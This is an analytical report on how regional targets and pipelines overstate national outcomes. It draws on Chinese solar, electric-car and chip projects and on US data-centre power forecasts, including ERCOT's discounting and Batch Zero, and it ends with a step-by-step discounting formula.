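Solar demand eventually far exceeded the 69 GW that manufacturers had planned for 2012. It grew 24-fold between 2011 and 2025, or about 26 per cent a year. At that average rate, it would have passed 69 GW in 2015, three years after the manufacturers' target date. In 2025, China alone installed more than four times that amount.

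The second glut will probably take longer to clear. The research firm CRU expects world installations to fall by about 12 per cent in 2026, to 590 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity*. If demand then grew by 10 per cent a year, it would reach China's 2025 capacity in about 2033. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, had similarly forecast, before most of the factories opened, that the capacity due by 2024 could meet annual world demand through 2032. By the early 2030s much of the equipment will be out of date. A newer type of cell, TOPCon, went from 8 to 70 per cent of the market in three years, so the demand that owners of factories making older types are waiting for may never come.

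Caixin Global's *China's Solar Industry Enters Painful Reset* (2026) put the listed solar companies' combined losses for 2025 at more than 50 billion yuan. The five largest manufacturers cut their workforce by over 30 per cent in 2024, and more than 40 smaller firms have gone bankrupt, been sold or left the industry. In December 2025 major producers set up a company to reduce excess capacity by buying and retiring inefficient polysilicon plants, but regulators halted the plan on antitrust grounds. The government planned to end the 9 per cent export tax rebate in April 2026, according to S&P Ratings (China)'s *China's Photovoltaic Industry* (2026).

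### Electric cars

China's national goal for electric cars was 2 million a year by 2020, counting battery, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles, which are officially called "new energy vehicles". The State Council first set the figure in 2012 as a target for yearly manufacturing capacity, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Electric vehicle regulation and law in China*. By 2017 ministers were using it as a target for annual output. *China to quadruple new energy vehicle production by 2020* (Deng, 2017) reported that China had made 517,000 such vehicles in 2016, so output would have to quadruple. A plan in April 2017 added a goal of more than 7 million for 2025, according to *The current situation of China's NEV market* (MarkLines, 2018).

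According to China Banking News, companies launched more than 200 projects between 2015 and the end of 2017, with investment of up to 1 trillion yuan, and announced plans for more than 20 million vehicles a year. That was ten times the 2020 goal. The total adds up company plans rather than provincial targets, so it tests local ambition only indirectly. But local governments competed for car factories, and they still do. Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, is building what Xinhua's *前10个月数据折射我国汽车产业求“新”向“智* (2026) calls a "100-billion-yuan car city", where BYD makes batteries.

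The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers counted about 1.37 million new energy vehicle sales in 2020. It counted 16.49 million in 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *New energy vehicle sales in China up 28.2 percent in 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 it counted 14.41 million, 11.3 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. The 2026 estimate in the table assumes the same growth in November and December.

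| Year | National goal (million) | Announced company plans (million) | Actual sales (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | over 20 | 1.37 |
| 2025 | over 7 | over 20 | 16.5 |
| 2026 | — | over 20 | about 18.4 |

For 2020 the national goal was about 50 per cent too high and the company plans were 15 times too high. By the end of that year the country had put 4.92 million electric vehicles on the road, very close to the cumulative target in its 2012 plan, according to ICCT (2021), a research body on clean transport. For 2025 the company plans were closer than the national goal. They were only about 20 per cent too high, while the national goal was less than half of actual sales. If sales keep growing by 11 per cent a year, they will pass 20 million in 2027.

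The firms that made those cars were not always the ones that had announced the projects. Cui Dongshu, of the China Passenger Car Association, said in 2018 that the overcapacity was only apparent because companies would not carry out every plan. Yinlong, a battery maker, for example, had already suspended production at some of its factories, and its 15-billion-yuan industrial park in Luoyang had reportedly stalled. The national total can be nearly right even when a list of projects is a poor guide to which ones will survive.

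Demand growth has also depended heavily on exports. From January to October 2026 Chinese firms exported 4.61 million electric vehicles, 130 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026). Sales inside China, calculated as total sales minus exports, fell by about a tenth between the two periods. In October alone, domestic retail sales of electric cars fell by 14 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *China's Car Sales Fall for 13th Straight Month in October* (2026). The government will cut the export tax rebate from 13 to 9 per cent in April 2027, just when sales are due to pass 20 million.

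China's car factories are using less of their capacity. They used 83 per cent of it in 2017, according to *四个信号同时亮起，中国汽车工业站在新一轮出清前夜* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The rate fell to 70.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to MarkLines' *China’s automotive manufacturing capacity utilization rate reaches 70.8% in Q2 2026* (2026), and to 66.2 per cent in the third, according to Trading Economics' *China Industrial Capacity Usage at Over 2-Year Low*. These figures cover all vehicle manufacturing, so they don't show how busy the electric-car lines are. Some of the idle capacity belongs to petrol-car makers, including foreign companies' joint ventures, which are under pressure from the switch to electric cars, according to Leggett's *China’s auto industry starts to restructure under market pressures* (2026).

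Observers disagree about whether weak carmakers have started to close. Yu (2026), in *China's EV boom enters a phase of overcapacity cleanup*, reports that a clean-up was under way in September. A *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by the German newspaper FAZ as *China's car industry is crashing at Home* (2026), concludes that the needed shakeout has not begun. Huxiu suggests that failures are now less visible because some weak carmakers sell their assets while buyers will still pay a reasonable price, whereas before 2025 most held on until they ran out of cash. Zhai (2026), in *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China’s Export Chaos*, blames local protectionism for the domestic price war. If local governments keep weak firms alive, a count of bankruptcies will understate how many of the original projects failed.

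### Wrong in size or wrong in date

A forecast has a size error when the quantity is wrong for the date the forecaster named. It has a timing error when the quantity is right but arrives on another date. Every timing error is also a size error for the original date, but the reverse isn't true, because some quantities never arrive. If the market grows at a steady rate,

delay in years = log(planned ÷ actual) ÷ log(1 + growth rate).

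In 2012, solar manufacturers planned to make 2.5 times as much as the world was buying. If demand grows 26 per cent a year from its 2011 level, the formula gives a delay of about four years before it catches up. At 10 per cent the delay would have been almost ten years, and with no growth the extra factories would have stayed idle for good. The same excess can therefore be short-lived or permanent, depending on later growth in demand, which is unknown when the factories open.

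The electric-car plans were about seven years early if their target date was 2020, though not all the companies named that date. For someone forecasting in 2018, the planned 20 million was no use for 2020 but a better guide to 2025 than the government's 7 million. AI targets have been early too. By CAICT's count, core AI industry revenue reached the provinces' combined 2020 target in 2021.

People study solar power and electric cars because China came to lead the world in them. The two industries are therefore a selected sample, and they don't show that high local totals are usually met, even if late. In big data, local governments also set targets at three times the national one, but their data centres ran half empty.

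### A chip factory that made no chips

An ambitious local project in chipmaking failed when it could not get the money it needed. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company planned a factory worth 128 billion yuan. Caixin Global's *Wuhan Gives Up on Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project* (2021) reports that a court froze the company's right to use its land in November 2019, during a dispute with an engineering contractor, and that by June 2020 the company was struggling to pay suppliers. According to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021), a local government report that July showed that 112.3 billion yuan had not arrived, which means Hongxin had received about 12 per cent of its announced investment. The company dismissed its last employees in early 2021.

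Peng's *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* describes the whole 128 billion yuan as having vanished, but most of it existed only in the plan. A forecaster who added 128 billion to a national total would have overstated it by 112 billion, even before considering whether the factory could make anything.

Hongxin's problems went beyond a lack of money. According to ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist*, its founders had only high school educations, and they persuaded a district government eager for a chip industry to invest billions of yuan. Hongxin hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former senior executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as chief executive, but he could not supply everything a working factory requires. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Foundry HSMC Runs Out of Money Claims Ex-CEO* argues that governments cannot build a chip industry by backing dozens of local rivals and waiting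 for the strongest to survive. Chipmakers have to master each generation of technology before the next, so newcomers cannot skip ahead.

Hongxin is an imperfect test of that argument because it ran out of cash first. Leng and Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, described it as the latest of several stalled Chinese chip projects. But local backing has sometimes worked, as when the city of Hefei supported ChangXin, now China's main maker of memory chips. A forecaster could have expected some local chip projects to succeed, but would have needed to judge each company's technology and funding to guess which.

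### How far AI meets the same conditions

Solar and electric car manufacturers could buy most of the technology they needed, whereas Hongxin could not buy chipmaking experience the same way. A new solar company could order a complete production line from an equipment maker, and a new carmaker could buy batteries and motors from suppliers.

AI involves both kinds of technology. A local firm can download a capable open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run, and adapt it for a hospital or factory. Most of the Chinese companies that had registered large models were working this way by 2025. But export controls prevent firms from freely buying the most advanced chips. Targets for AI applications therefore resemble solar targets more closely than targets for training advanced models do.

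The supply of inputs also grew quickly in the industries that succeeded. The price of polysilicon fell from 230,000 to 65,000 yuan a tonne in 2023, as supply far outgrew demand. S&P Ratings (China) writes that oversupply has replaced technology and resource limits as the solar industry's main problem, so producers overcame limits that were once real. Battery supply grew too, and by 2025 China had 84 per cent of the world's battery manufacturing capacity, according to Clean Investment Monitor, which tracks clean technology investment.

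Some of AI's inputs can grow just as fast. Chinese builders can finish a large data centre within a year, but high-bandwidth memory is likely to limit chip production for longer. If ChangXin's memory output grows as much as analysts expect by 2028, computing targets that look impossible for 2027 could be met a few years late. If it doesn't, the targets will be too high. Forecasters should therefore check memory production before deciding whether the targets are too early or too high.

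Government support and exports also gave solar and electric-car makers customers. In 2016 an electric-car buyer could receive up to 100,000 yuan in subsidies, according to CMS. Provinces and large cities added their own policies, which *China's Electric Vehicle Horizon* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys. When demand at home was too small, manufacturers could export panels and cars.

Local governments subsidise demand for AI too, through vouchers for computing time, and by late 2026 demand for advanced computing exceeded what operators could supply. If demand at home weakened, AI computing centres would have more trouble finding replacement customers than carmakers did in 2026, because computing is harder to export. Firms can sell AI services to foreigners over the internet, but a county's computing centre would need fast connections and foreign customers willing to send their data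 to China. Chinese companies currently mostly buy computing power abroad instead of selling it there.

### Leadership or waste

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sees the solar gluts as a warning. Between 2005 and 2024, makers of solar cells and modules received support worth nearly 3.2 per cent of their revenue, the most of the 15 industries in its database, where the average was 0.9 per cent. Its analysts argue that subsidies kept firms investing regardless of demand, pushed prices below some companies' costs and drove producers elsewhere out of business. Producers in member countries such as Germany, Japan and the United States made 80 per cent of the world's module shipments in 2005 but under 10 per cent by 2023.

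The opposing view is that the excess gave China a lasting lead. CSIS argues that the 2012 crisis left fewer but stronger firms, and that the current one is having the same effect. In 2024 China made 93 per cent of the world's polysilicon and 86 per cent of its modules, and Chinese firms now also lead in several newer cell types. Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* presents Chinese researchers' rebuttal of the idea that subsidies explain the success of these industries. *The China "Solar Dominance" Panic* defends the glut on the grounds that each fall in price makes solar power cheaper than fossil fuels in more of the world, so an industry that only breaks even can still be worth having.

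These views differ mainly over who should bear the cost. Listed solar companies lost 50 billion yuan in 2025, or about 0.09 yuan for every watt of modules China made that year, when a watt often sold for less than 1 yuan. Shareholders, lenders and local governments bore those losses, while buyers worldwide got cheaper panels. No one knows how much of China's lead would have survived with half as many factories, but the glut did help cause the extra installation at home that the provinces had not planned for.

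The case for overbuilding is weaker for AI computing centres than for solar power. A solar panel installed during a glut generates power for decades, but an idle AI chip loses much of its value within a few years. Solar firms also learned to make better cells by making a lot of them, whereas the operator of a half-empty computing centre learns little about making chips. Huawei and ChangXin learn from each generation they produce, so a county's purchase of Chinese-made chips could raise national capacity later even if the county's own machines stand idle. The gain is smaller if those makers would otherwise have sold the chips to busier customers, as they probably would have while chips are scarce.

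## US states: data-centre pipelines, power forecasts and state AI programmes

American utilities' power forecasts add up to more data centres than the country is likely to build. One cause is that a developer can ask several utilities for power and then build in only one place. Each utility adds the request to its forecast, so anyone who sums the forecasts counts the same building several times. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically high load factors'*, a digest of a trade-press story, calls this "ghost booking".

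### One data centre, several requests

Suppose a developer wants one data centre of 300 megawatts (MW), and each utility it approaches has a 40 per cent chance of offering power in time. One request gives a 40 per cent chance of opening on schedule, three give 78 per cent and five give 92 per cent. A request costs little compared with a year's delay, so the developer has good reason to file several. If it files three, the utilities' forecasts together include 900 MW, but the expected load is 235 MW.

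Utilities would still overcount even if each knew its own chances exactly. If a developer asks three utilities for 300 MW each to supply one data centre, and each weights its request at 40 per cent, their forecasts add up to 360 MW. That total is too high because two or three of them may offer power, but the developer will accept only one offer.

A completion rate taken from past requests avoids this error because those requests include the duplicates that developers dropped. In the example it is 235 ÷ 900, or 26 per cent. But the rate is accurate only while developers duplicate requests as much as before. If they start approaching five utilities each, the old rate gives a forecast of 392 MW from 1,500 MW of requests, about 40 per cent more than the 277 MW a forecaster should expect. Power shortages encourage extra requests, so the old rate is likely to be least accurate when power is scarce.

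Some utilities now ask about duplicate requests. AEP Texas wants customers to disclose overlapping requests, prove their finances and control of the site, and provide money up front for construction, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. But disclosing a duplicate request to one utility doesn't remove it from another utility's forecast, especially in a different state.

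### How large the excess is

Wilson and colleagues, at the consultancy Grid Strategies, found an excess of about 25 GW in utilities' data-centre forecasts, but this excess may be recent. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) shows that forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand from all causes rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Wilson told Latitude Media, in *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*, that "we think the data center number is too high".

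Forecasts of energy use contain a further error. According to Energy Central, Grid Strategies found that utilities assumed a load factor of 96 per cent for new load, meaning that average demand would be 96 per cent of peak demand. Wilson called that unrealistic, since even AI data centres stop for maintenance. This error multiplies the error in peak demand. If the right peak is the market analysts' 65 GW instead of the utilities' 90 GW, and the right load factor is 80 per cent, the utilities have overstated peak demand by 38 per cent and annual electricity use by 66 per cent.

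London Economics International, another consultancy, compared the forecasts with chip supply in *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025). It reported that meeting the forecasts for regions with 77 per cent of the US power market would require 90 per cent of the world's chip supply through 2030, even if chipmakers expanded quickly. If the rest of the country grew at the same pace, the United States would need 117 per cent of world supply.

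That is impossible, and a plausible total is lower still, because other countries buy chips too. If the United States gets 72 per cent of the world's chips, as Epoch AI estimates, regions with 77 per cent of the American market would get about 55 per cent, and their forecasts would be roughly 60 per cent too high. The figure is rough partly because data centres also use chips that do no AI work. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group that may have welcomed a low estimate of the need for power plants, commissioned the full study, *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). Grid Strategies reached the same conclusion by a different method, so the forecasts are fairly certain to be too high, though by how much is much less certain.

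### How Texas discounts a request

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has published its discounts in unusual detail. Utilities send it two kinds of request. Contracts are backed by a signed agreement and a financial commitment, while officer letters have only a utility executive's attestation that the project is viable. According to ERCOT's *Long term Load Forecast* (2025), state law requires it to accept the letters as reasonable, although it has little data to verify them.

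ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025-2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) compares what utilities submitted for 2030 in 2024 and in 2025. Contracts rose from 64 to 132, officer letters from 92 to 281, and data-centre load from 29.6 GW to 78 GW. Part of the increase came from better coverage, as 17 utilities responded in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) explains how it adjusted these figures, using projects due to start between 2022 and 2024. The adjustment for a 100 MW data centre with an officer letter has three steps.

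1. ERCOT moves the start date back by 180 days, the average delay.
2. It cuts the load to 49.8 per cent, or 49.8 MW, because the average data centre's peak consumption was only that share of what it had requested.
3. It cuts the result to 55.4 per cent, or 27.6 MW, because only that share of the officer-letter projects due in 2024 had started drawing power.

A data centre with a contract skips the third step and counts as 49.8 MW.

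In June 2025 a member of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, sharply questioned an ERCOT vice president over "the math" behind the factors, S&P Global reported. The commission let ERCOT use reduced figures, but in a different form. According to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), the transmission plan counted contracted loads in full and dropped the 180-day delay, but kept the 27.6 MW for an officer letter. A contracted 100 MW data centre therefore counted as 49.8 MW in April and 100 MW in June.

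Dropping the delay was reasonable, because the April method counted lateness twice. ERCOT measured the 55.4 per cent in February 2025, when projects due in late 2024 had had little time to start. If due dates were spread evenly over 2024 and every project that started did so 180 days late, only projects due by the end of August, two-thirds of the total, could have been running by then. The 55.4 per cent would then be consistent with about 83 per cent of projects eventually starting. A forecaster who applies both the 55.4 per cent and the delay assumes that some late projects will never start, and then delays the rest.

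The 49.8 per cent figure has a similar weakness. The oldest of these data centres had been open for about three years, and operators add servers gradually, so their peak consumption may still rise. But customers often request more power than they will ever use, and no one yet knows how much of the unused half will stay unused. A forecast for 2031 should probably use a higher share than one for 2027.

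### The forecasts against the summer of 2026

Summer 2026 demand allows an early check. The table shows peak demand in GW, with the utilities' figures and ERCOT's adjusted forecast both as of April 2025.

| Year | Utilities' figures | ERCOT's adjusted forecast | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 94 | 85.8 | 85.5 or less |
| 2026 | 109 | 94.7 | 91 |
| 2027 | 138 | 104.3 | |
| 2028 | 173 | 121.5 | |
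| 2029 | 197 | 128.9 | |
| 2030 | 208 | 138.9 | |
| 2031 | 218 | 144.5 | |

The record of 85.5 GW from August 2023 still stood at the end of 2025, so no exact figure is needed for that year. The 2026 figure is the record set on 22 July, as reported by Utility Dive.

For 2026, the utilities' total for peak demand was 20 per cent too high and ERCOT's adjusted forecast was 4 per cent too high. ERCOT's discounts were less accurate than the 4 per cent error suggests, because most of the peak came from homes, shops and factories that were already there. Demand grew by 5.5 GW from the old record, while the adjusted forecast implied growth of 9.1 GW and the utilities' figures implied 23.5 GW. ERCOT therefore overstated growth by about two-thirds, and the utilities' figure was about four times the actual growth.

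One summer is weak evidence, since ERCOT calculated that the weather alone could move the 2025 peak between 78.6 and 85 GW. The summer of 2026 was hot, which should have raised demand and made the high forecasts look more accurate. Peak demand also leaves out some of the computing load. ERCOT found that "large flexible loads", customers who react quickly to power prices, cut their use by about half in the peak hours of summer.

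### From 368 GW to a shorter list

The utilities' figures grew much larger in 2026. Senate Bill 6, a state law passed in 2025, had directed ERCOT to include their large-load data, according to Utility Dive. The preliminary forecast, published in April, projected that demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record. It also projected 112 GW for 2026, which ERCOT soon cut to between 90 and 98 GW, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). The actual peak was near the bottom of that range.

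ERCOT (2026) also published the state of its queue that month.

| Stage of the request | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved, not yet operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 | 1% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

The 1 per cent at the bottom is not a completion rate, because many of the requests were only months old and some customers wanted power as late as 2033. In 2025, ERCOT received 225 new requests through a process built for 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

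The queue's 445.8 GW total is implausible as a forecast of AI capacity. Data centres made up about 89 per cent of the queue in June. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, that share of the total would run about 265 million H100s, or 13 times the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

In May ERCOT gave the regulator two ways to reduce the forecast. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) describes the first as a realisation rate, the share of computing loads expected by 1 March 2026 that had started. The second used the results of "Batch Zero", a new procedure that studies all requests of 75 MW or more together instead of one at a time. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, partly because the industry had scrutinised its criteria more. The commission agreed in June (ERCOT, 2026).

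Batch Zero sorts requests by how far their engineering studies have progressed. Mature projects become "base load" and keep their full allocation. Some others become "studied load", and ERCOT works out how much of each request the grid can serve in each year from 2028 to 2032. The rest wait for a later batch. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) gives a preliminary count as of 28 July.

| Preliminary status | Projects | GW |
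|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Left out, no computer model supplied | 47 | 20 |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The eligible projects total about 205 GW, twice the "100+" GW that ERCOT had expected in June. The 315 projects without a study average 870 MW, while the 150 most mature average 433 MW. Counting projects instead of megawatts would therefore understate how much of the queue is immature.

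Batch Zero is a better filter than an officer letter, but it tests readiness, not outcomes. An allocation also limits what a customer may draw and doesn't predict what it will draw. If the 65 GW of base load behaved like the data centres of 2022 to 2024, it would peak at about 32 GW. The realisation rate that the commission chose not to use would have captured some of the failures that paperwork cannot reveal, although it would have come from a period with fewer duplicates. The commission could have combined the two methods by applying the rate to the shorter list.

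Texas has also changed the evidence it requires from developers during the year. The Batch Zero rules included site control, milestones and nonrefundable fees, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. In September the commission adopted its own interconnection standards without the nonrefundable fee it had proposed in March, and gave projects more time to meet their deadlines, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. A nonrefundable fee discourages duplicate requests more than a refundable deposit does, so forecasters may need to discount future Texas requests more than they would have under the March proposal.

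On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott delayed the list by ordering a pause on new data-centre connections while officials audited the projects' owners, public incentives, and plans for power and water. *ERCOT Batch Zero* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that ERCOT missed its deadline for classifying requests and sent utilities conditional classifications on 3 September. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that the pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast. The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026).

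By September, ERCOT's long-term forecast was for peak load to reach 154 GW in 2035, Utility Dive reported. In April, ERCOT had forecast 368 GW for 2032, more than twice as much.

### What happened to past requests

Records of requests to connect power plants to the grid go back much further than those for data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks power plant requests across grids with about 97 per cent of US generating capacity. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 13 per cent of the capacity developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. Developers had withdrawn most of the rest.

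Developers of power plants and data centres have some of the same reasons to file requests early and often, since that is how they find out when they can connect and at what price. But a power plant has to sell its electricity locally, while a data centre can serve distant customers and may be worth much more per megawatt. A company that has already bought its chips also has a strong reason to finish. The 13 per cent is therefore more useful as a warning about queues than as a rate to apply to data centres. Applied to ERCOT's April queue, it would give 58 GW, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

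Recent changes at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, show how much a queue's size depends on its rules. PJM closed its queue of proposed power plants to new requests in 2022 while it worked through the backlog, and the queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global. More than 200 GW of new projects then qualified for the first round under new rules that give priority to projects that are ready. A forecaster who used the queue to measure future supply would have mistaken these changes for a collapse and a boom within a few months.

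Queues shrank in other regions too. New York's fell from 136 GW to 46 GW in one year and to 26 GW by 2026. The American Public Power Association reports that developers across the country withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, and that the laboratory thinks reforms may have played a part.

PJM's demand forecast also combines its own model of ordinary use with figures that utilities submit for large customers. Its experience with power plants suggests that a queue of data centres could shrink just as quickly if PJM asked for more commitment. The drop would show which requests were weak, but it wouldn't mean that companies wanted less computing.

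### Real demand that looks speculative

Completion records look the same whether a project dropped out because its developer was never serious or because no one could supply the power. The broker Marex (2026) lists bottlenecks, optimism and deliberate overstatement together as reasons why announced data-centre capacity exceeds what gets delivered, but these require different corrections. Capacity that developers exaggerated will never appear, whereas capacity held up by a slow grid may arrive some years late, as happened with Chinese solar demand.

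Supply is a constraint in Texas. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80 per cent of the new large loads seeking connection will lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). AEP Texas alone has contracts for 41 GW of new load by 2030, equal to 45 per cent of the state's record peak. Those customers passed its tests of commitment, but AEP warns that the timing depends on available resources.

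Low forecasts can be wrong too. S&P Global projected in July 2026 that data centres in ERCOT's territory would need about 4 GW in 2026, up from 2.2 GW in 2025, and perhaps 8 GW by the end of the decade. Utilities' figure for 2030 was 78 GW, almost ten times as much. If the 65 GW of base-load projects started by 2030 and drew half the power they requested, they would use about four times S&P Global's 8 GW. For that forecast to be right, most of the projects that have finished their studies would have to fail, shrink or slip past 2030. That is possible given the shortage of power plants, but it is a strong assumption.

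National estimates have risen even when analysts separate projects by stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, used state data on data centres in operation, under construction and announced. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent today. Its range for 2030 demand is 60 per cent higher than in its previous scenarios. Grid Strategies' total implies a share of over 15 per cent if the utilities are right, which is near the top of EPRI's range.

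Past growth supports some of this. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2026), which summarises a guide to help regulators judge such forecasts, puts the data-centre share of US electricity at about 2 per cent in 2020 and 4.4 per cent in 2023. A utility that had assumed steady growth from 2020 would have made a forecast for 2023 that was much too low.

Some future demand may never reach a utility's forecast, because data centres can build their own power plants. A bill in the US Senate would exempt large customers that are entirely off the grid from regulation by FERC and the Department of Energy. Texas RE (2026), which oversees grid reliability in Texas, suggested in slides presented in June that utilities would probably oppose the bill, since it would encourage customers to leave the grid and reduce utilities' revenue. If it became law, regional power forecasts would miss more of the country's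 computing capacity, and some requests for grid connections would disappear from the queue even though the developers went on to build.

### State incentives and public computing

Governors' investment totals have the same problems as the power forecasts. At a summit in Pittsburgh in July 2025, politicians and companies announced more than $90 billion of energy and AI investment for Pennsylvania. The announcements that day included $25 billion that Google planned to spend on data centres across PJM's territory. If all 13 states in that territory listed the full amount, it would add $325 billion to their combined total.

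Most states also offer data centres tax breaks, usually an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. By contrast, the economist Timothy Bartik concluded from a review of earlier research, *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), that incentives typically tip between 2 and 25 per cent of the business decisions they reward.

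Virginia's figure may still be right, because servers are expensive, companies replace them every few years, and a data centre can often serve the same customers from a neighbouring state. But it measures only Virginia's gain, which includes projects that would otherwise have gone to states such as Ohio. Suppose companies build 100 MW in Virginia and 90 MW of it depends on the exemption. If 80 of those 90 MW would otherwise have gone to other states, the country has gained only 10 MW. When most states offer similar exemptions, they also cancel much of one another's advantage, leaving servers somewhat cheaper nationally. That could bring some extra construction when chips and power are plentiful, but it can do little while both are scarce.

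Public computing programmes are different, since the state helps pay for machines that universities would probably not have bought. Some are much further along than others. New York's Empire AI, a computing centre shared by the state's universities, began in 2024 with over $400 million in announced funding. The state promised up to $275 million, and universities and private donors were to provide the rest. Researchers started using a small first machine at the University at Buffalo later that year. In California, Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report by January 2027, but the law provided no money for it.

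A list of state AI programmes would give both equal weight, although at those dates one had a working machine and the other had neither a budget nor a design. Neither could change a national forecast much. If Empire AI spent its entire $400 million on chips and servers at the Chinese price of about 300,000 yuan per H200, it could buy around 9,300 H200s. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's 72 per cent share applies to its world total. Empire AI matters to researchers in New York who would otherwise have no access to such chips, and anyone forecasting universities' share of AI research should count it separately.

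## How to discount and reweight the regional total

No single percentage discount turns a sum of regional figures into a sound national forecast. Halving the totals would have brought the Texas power requests closer to the outcome but moved China's wind and solar targets further from it. Forecasters do better to correct each error separately, in an order that avoids correcting the same error twice.

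### The steps in order

1. Fix the quantity and the date. "AI capacity in 2028" is too vague, but "AI chips switched on in mainland China at the end of 2028, in H100-equivalents" is a quantity someone can later check.
2. Assign each item a stage: announced, funded, built or in use.
3. Remove duplicates, so that each chip, building or yuan counts once.
4. Multiply each item by the completion rate of comparable past projects.
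5. Convert the result to the chosen unit.
6. Cap the total at what the scarcest shared input allows.
7. Reconcile the total with a national estimate that someone made by a different route.
8. Test the whole procedure on past years.

The first six steps amount to one formula:

F = min(K, Σ dᵢ × xᵢ × pᵢ × vᵢ)

F is the forecast of the chosen quantity at the chosen date, and Σ sums over every item i on the list. Each item has size xᵢ, in the unit its owner announced. The duplicate correction, dᵢ, is 1 for an item that appears once and 1/n for each appearance of an item that appears n times. The completion rate, pᵢ, is the share of past capacity at the same stage that was ready after the same length of time. It is 1 for anything already in place. The conversion factor, vᵢ, is how much of the chosen quantity one unit of the item yields, such as H100-equivalents per megawatt. K is the most that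 the shared input allows, in the same unit as F.

Revenue targets have no stages, so for them the base-year correction replaces steps 2 to 5. For investment funds, pᵢ is the product of the rates for raising and investing the money.

Large projects open in phases, so each phase needs its own entry. Cloudburst, a data-centre developer, announced a 1.2-gigawatt (GW) campus in Texas, with only the first 50 megawatts (MW) due in 2026. Some published estimates nevertheless listed all 1.2 GW for that year, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Anyone using those estimates would have counted 1.2 GW as delayed when at most 50 MW was late.

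### A pipeline of 74 gigawatts

The building-by-building count of Chinese data centres by Everlyn and colleagues makes a convenient example. It has 24 GW in place, about 20 GW with delivery dates and about 30 GW that developers have only announced, for a naive sum of 74 GW. Suppose the forecast is for the end of 2028, and assume that by then 80 per cent of the dated capacity and 25 per cent of the announced capacity will be in place. The forecast is then

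24 + (0.80 × 20) + (0.25 × 30) = 47.5 GW,

or 64 per cent of the naive sum. Nobody has measured either rate for China, so the table also shows a low and a high case.

| Stage | Listed (GW) | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Dated | 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) | 19 (95%) |
| Announced | 30 | 1.5 (5%) | 7.5 (25%) | 15 (50%) |
| Total | 74 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 58 |

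The rate for announced projects affects the forecast most. Each percentage point changes the total by 0.3 GW, compared with 0.2 GW for the dated rate, and the announced rate is also much less certain. Varying the announced rate across its range changes the forecast by 13.5 GW, compared with 7 GW for the dated rate. A forecaster with limited time should therefore use it to find out which announced projects have land and power.

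Everlyn and colleagues track deliveries as far ahead as 2032, so some of the dated 20 GW may be due after 2028. If 5 GW of that is, the 80 per cent applies to only 15 GW and the forecast falls to 43.5 GW.

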